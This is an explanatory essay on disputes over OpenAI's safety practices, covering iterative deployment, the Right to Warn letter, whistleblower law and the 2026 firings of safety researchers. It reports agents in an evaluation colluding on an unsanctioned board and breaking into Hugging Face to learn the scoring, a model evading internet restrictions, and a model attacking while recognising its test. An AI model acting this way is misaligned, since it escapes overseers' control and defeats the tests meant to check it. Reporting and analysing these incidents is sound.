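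Robinson also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built significantly more capable systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) paraphrases his reasons, which are that researchers lack even a complete definition of alignment and that models may already be clever enough to recognise a test and disguise their behaviour.

### The case for releasing in steps

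OpenAI defended the method most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The company had once imagined AGI arriving in a sudden jump. In that case, it would make sense to prepare by treating weak models with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld its text generator GPT-2. It later came to see AGI as one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying how people use the current one.

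This is a serious response to uncertainty, because no group of testers can think of everything that millions of people will try. A company that waits until it has foreseen every failure may wait forever, or may eventually release a much stronger system to a public that has no experience with weaker ones. Accepting frequent small failures is then a way to avoid one large failure, and a company that admits its ignorance has more reason to accept them than one that thinks it understands its product. OpenAI can therefore agree with Robinson that its method guarantees failures while denying that this is a defect.

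The industries Robinson admires also learned from accidents. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, made this point about aviation in response to the essay, according to another Chinese site, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. He added that aviation had developed slowly enough to absorb its lessons. He compared AI's last few years to going straight from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers, and said AI did not have time to learn at aviation's pace. His response supports both OpenAI's account of how safety knowledge develops and Robinson's fear that there will be too little time to develop it.

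A further difficulty with the nuclear comparison is that engineers know what a meltdown is and can calculate the conditions that lead to one, whereas by Robinson's own account nobody can fully define alignment. Backups and checklists work best against failures that people already understand, such as a badly configured network or an unanswered alarm. Developers cannot use them to determine whether a model has the right goals. Robinson therefore demands new science, but OpenAI can reply that researchers may need capable models to develop it.

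### When a failure is survivable

A company can learn from its failures only if each one is survivable and someone notices it in time. Suppose a company launches 12 models and each has a 10% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is about 72%. If one failure in a hundred is irreparable, the chance of an irreparable failure over all 12 launches is about 1.2%. If the models become more powerful and one failure in five is irreparable, that chance rises to about 22%, even though the company is no more careless than before. To bring it back to 1.2%, the company would have to cut the failure rate of each launch from 10% to 0.5%.

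In its strongest form, Robinson's argument is that a method can work well for years and then become reckless without changing, so OpenAI's past success with its method is weak evidence that the method is still safe. The argument depends on the claim that irreparable failures have become much more likely, which is a prediction.

Robinson supported this argument with a warning from Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September and sat on the committee with the final say on safety decisions. Christiano had written that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. OpenAI could hardly dismiss his warning as an outsider's misunderstanding. Anyone who accepts Christiano's assessment has to explain why learning from failures is still a suitable plan.

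华尔街见闻 reports that Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, thought iterative deployment might have made sense for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but no longer did. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after almost nine years, agreed with Robinson's central criticism and said that safety practices that were adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. A popular commentator who posts as roon replied to Brundage that iterative deployment had been a huge success. All three could be right, because a method that worked for GPT-3 could fail for later models.

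### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

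The phrase fits the logic of iterative deployment, since the world survived the failure, METR could study it, and OpenAI could improve its safeguards. But iterative deployment is supposed to proceed through releases, each made while the stakes are low, and here the harm reached another company before OpenAI had released the model. Saunders wanted more testing before launch, and that testing had itself become dangerous.

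The incident does not quite match Saunders's prediction either. He feared OpenAI would overlook a dangerous capability, but in July the company was measuring its agents' hacking ability and failed to contain them. The incident is closer to his general warning about AI systems conducting cyberattacks on their own, though it was far less severe than the catastrophe he described.

OpenAI's controls failed again after it strengthened its security. The company reported that a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had designed it to do so. Someone stopped the run manually two and a half hours after the alert, according to 华尔街见闻.

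This second failure is better evidence for Robinson than the first. OpenAI had just had its warning, and its monitor detected the problem, but the connection between the alarm and a shutdown failed. Nuclear engineers have known how to design and test such connections for decades, and getting this one right required no new theory of alignment. No harm was reported from the two and a half hours, but that is a long time for a system that works much faster than the people watching it.

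### What OpenAI did in its favour

Some of OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits its stated caution. It let METR investigate the break-in, and METR published findings that embarrassed the company. Saunders had asked for this kind of outside scrutiny. It resembles an air crash inquiry, except that METR needed the company's permission to begin.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the last week of September 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests, Constantin reports. 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes the decision as a delay over safety concerns. It came at an awkward time, on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference. Saunders had accused the company of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigour, but here it did the opposite, which counts against the claim that its tests are only for show.

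Responding to Robinson, a spokesperson said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. These measures address the failures of the summer, but they came afterward. Iterative deployment is supposed to work this way, and Robinson objected to that approach.

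Better testing has limits if a model can tell that it is being tested. 华尔街见闻 describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra launched an unauthorised attack, often noting in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. The model may have misbehaved because it recognised the test, or it might have done the same in the real world. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, concluded that good behaviour could not show whether GPT-6 Astra was aligned, because the model was too aware of being evaluated and the time for testing was too short. OpenAI had good reason to shelve a model that failed its tests, but passing them would not have shown that the model was safe.

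### Leaving rich

Many readers were more interested in Robinson's money than in his argument. The essay drew 146 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and 凤凰网 reports that most questioned Robinson. One commenter mocked him as someone who had earned enough from AI to speak freely about it. On X, someone proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Others suspected a publicity stunt ahead of OpenAI's stock market listing. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention.

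Asking for disclosure is reasonable, but the pay system explains much of the timing even if the critics are sincere. Staff who leave lose their unvested shares, and OpenAI's old exit agreements put even vested equity at risk. People who could not afford to lose that money had a strong reason to stay quiet, so the critics the public hears from will tend to be rich. Some of Robinson's defenders made this point and added that being able to afford to speak does not make a person's claims false. The complaint also does not fit Kokotajlo, who had been willing to give up his equity to stay free to speak.

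The executives have money at stake too. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said the AI executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying. Former employees who still own shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company, while executives who reassure the public stand to gain. Financial interest is a reason to be careful with claims that rest on someone's word, such as Robinson's remark about the level of care, but it matters little for the failed shutdown, which OpenAI reported itself.

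Robinson's past work raises a harder question than his wealth does, because if OpenAI was not being careful enough, he had helped it present its launches to the public. He oversaw the public reports on the risks of 12 launches, and on 10 September 2026, less than a month before his essay appeared, he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. He partly answers the question in his essay, writing that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, and that he had concluded the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

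## The Right to Warn letter and who may tell the public

Robinson concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside OpenAI. But outsiders can only press a company about dangers they know of, and much of the information they need is confidential. Two years earlier, thirteen people from AI companies had asked for more freedom to share it. Their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in AI, endorsed the letter.

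### The reasoning behind the letter

The signatories cited risks that AI companies themselves acknowledge, from greater inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that outsiders cannot judge how well a company is handling these risks, because only the company knows what its systems can do and how well its safeguards work. Companies had weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories doubted that every company would volunteer it, since companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they did not think special forms of corporate governance would change this.

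That left employees to warn the public. They knew about the risks, but their broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company that might be causing those risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people from punishment for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work, but they focus on illegal acts. In 2024 a company could legally take many of the risks in the letter, so an employee who reported them had little protection.

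In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, Hilton called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "well-drafted and thorough", but said commercial pressure might leave the teams that apply it too little time to do the work. If they discovered that OpenAI had broken a commitment, they could complain only to OpenAI, and the public had no good way to find out.

Five weeks later The Washington Post similarly reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o, a new model, to meet the company's own May launch date. In a letter to Altman about the report, US Senator Grassley (2024) noted that employees said the company had "squeezed" the safety process, and that the episode had prompted several of them to speak out.

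The June letter includes no such example and accuses no company of a specific unsafe act. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, found this "baffling". He wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control, but instead read about regulations and non-disclosure agreements. He wanted the signatories to speak out immediately and accept the consequences. He suggested that if OpenAI took all their money, such smart people could write books.

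Kokotajlo had already done part of what Hammond asked by risking his equity, but his confidentiality agreement still limited what he could reveal. Hammond's advice also works only for employees who are unusually brave or rich. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed under his own name because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust, and he wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. His request was reasonable even without a scandal, because staff need a reporting channel before a danger appears. But Hammond was right that the letter gave readers little to judge, and by itself it is not evidence that OpenAI was doing anything dangerous.

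### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with money a person had already earned. This principle targeted contracts like OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements.

Under the second principle, a company would give current and former staff a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Staff could check that the company had no way to identify them, and their concerns would reach people who do not report to its managers.

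Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism. Staff could raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

Under the fourth principle, which is much more controversial, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate process for anonymously reporting concerns to all the bodies named in the second principle, staff should use it first. Until then, they said, staff should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

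This leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Suppose an employee reports that a test was too short, and the board investigates and disagrees. The employee may think the process has failed, while the board thinks it has worked. A company without such a process would be in an even weaker position, because its staff could go straight to the public.

That was partly the intention. Mowshowitz summarises Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, as saying that the goal was to get companies to create a proper internal procedure that staff would use. He thought OpenAI was unlikely to do so unless inaction had consequences. Under the fourth principle, the consequence is a risk of public disclosures, which a company could reduce by building an internal channel that its staff trusted.

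### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI, called the letter "a serious error". He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but thought that disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous" even if whoever disclosed it meant well. He thought the fourth principle gave safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal whatever they saw fit.

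He also thought it would damage the trust that let safety staff speak. AI researchers had long been free to talk in public about the chance of catastrophe, he wrote, and their bosses had supported this as long as the researchers did not share confidential information. If product teams came to think safety staff might sabotage a launch or criticise it publicly afterwards, they would stop inviting them to meetings, and safety staff would know less and have less influence.

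"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, given the limits in the letter, although Achiam was right that an employee's own judgement would often decide the matter. His point about trust is harder to answer. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that a company can welcome objections made internally, but not that it would tolerate people taking confidential information outside, which was Achiam's worry.

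Achiam would have accepted a narrower promise that protected people who discussed risks without revealing confidential material. That promise would have covered most of what Leike and Kokotajlo said in public, but it would not have helped an employee who knew that a company had skipped a safety test, because the evidence would usually be confidential.

Mowshowitz supported the first three principles and thought the fourth went too far. He did not believe a company would keep a promise not to retaliate, and thought people who face a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the punishment. But it seemed reasonable to him to ask that companies at least not sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm, even if they fired them.

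OpenAI said it welcomed debate and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, but it did not say which principles it accepted. Google declined to comment.

### What staff can do now

OpenAI has moved furthest on the first principle. Besides withdrawing the non-disparagement agreements, it removed a clause that had let it take vested equity from anyone it fired for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. Hilton credited the company for this but said staff might still fear being fired and sued for damages.

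By July 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers could therefore challenge OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements as "illegally restrictive" without proving that its models were unsafe. Grassley asked Altman to say by 15 August 2024 whether OpenAI had changed the agreements, and how often since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities.

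On the second principle, OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and promises in its published policy on raising concerns not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. However, hotline reports go to the company, and the letter had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, provides part of that route. Since January 2026 it has barred developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, update the person who reported every month and brief their directors every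 quarter.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect contractors or engineers on other teams who discover a danger. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI system helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Of the risks named in the letter, this definition covers the most serious, loss of control, but leaves out inequality and most misinformation.

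In May 2025 Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports to regulators, Congress or a superior about a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The failure would not have to be illegal, and the bill has no 50-casualty threshold.

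In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for people who work with AI developers to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. EU protection against retaliation for such reports has applied since August 2026. The EU's general whistleblower law comes closest to the letter's fourth principle. It can protect people who go public if they have good reason to believe the public faces imminent danger or irreversible damage, or if the authorities fail to act on a report in time. But it protects them only if they are reporting a breach of EU law, and the AI Act mostly concerns systems that companies put on the European market. The Act may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. An employee in San Francisco would also find it hard to enforce EU protection against an American employer.

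SB 53 and Grassley's bill have no equivalent of that rule. Neither protects an employee who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside safety group.

### The firings of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

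Aschenbrenner's firing in spring 2024 had led to a similar dispute. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security.

OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a "significant breach of trust", EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

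That statement answered a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published a day earlier. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that they had not told the news site The Information about a design that might make new OpenAI models harder to monitor, and that they did not know who had. They said the leak had harmed their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

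They then answered the suspicions about each person:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still writing some of them. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
- Balesni had discussed monitoring with people at other organisations, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
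- Wang had access to an executive's email because she had needed it for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, and it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also mentioned a rumour about sharing a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They also recommended that it preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, including by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. Finally, they recommended that it support open discussions with outside safety researchers and set clear rules for those discussions.

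OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. It shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

### What outsiders cannot determine

None of the three says they published confidential information in protest, so the case tests the letter's third principle more than its fourth. The signatories wanted staff to be free to take concerns to independent organisations like METR, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the three met that condition, and only people who have seen the messages can judge.

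Korbak can speak firsthand about what OpenAI told him, and Wang about what she did with the emails. Balesni's claim that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" is an inference about other people's motives. OpenAI's accusation is harder to assess because the company has not named the documents, recipients or rules involved. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR. But NPR paraphrased OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

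A company may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but those do not explain why, if Korbak's account is right, the company gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. METR could say what it received from him, but it declined to comment to NPR. It would also help to know whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs.

The firings could frighten other staff even if OpenAI was right about all three. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". People who cannot see what the three did wrong may avoid even legitimate contact with outsiders. Korbak and colleagues complained that everyone at OpenAI was now guessing what was allowed.

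This is also a problem for Achiam's 2024 argument, which relied on a single rule that everyone understood. His later agreement with Robinson about the company's safety practices doesn't mean he was wrong about leaks. But "don't share confidential information" is hard to follow for someone whose job is to explain a security incident to outside investigators.

OpenAI has a safety reason to be strict about information. Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have stolen its best models, and Aschenbrenner warned about espionage. A company that took these warnings seriously would tighten its control of information and might fire people who broke the rules. It would also need to tell its staff exactly what they could share with METR, because it depends on outside evaluators to find the dangers its own tests miss.
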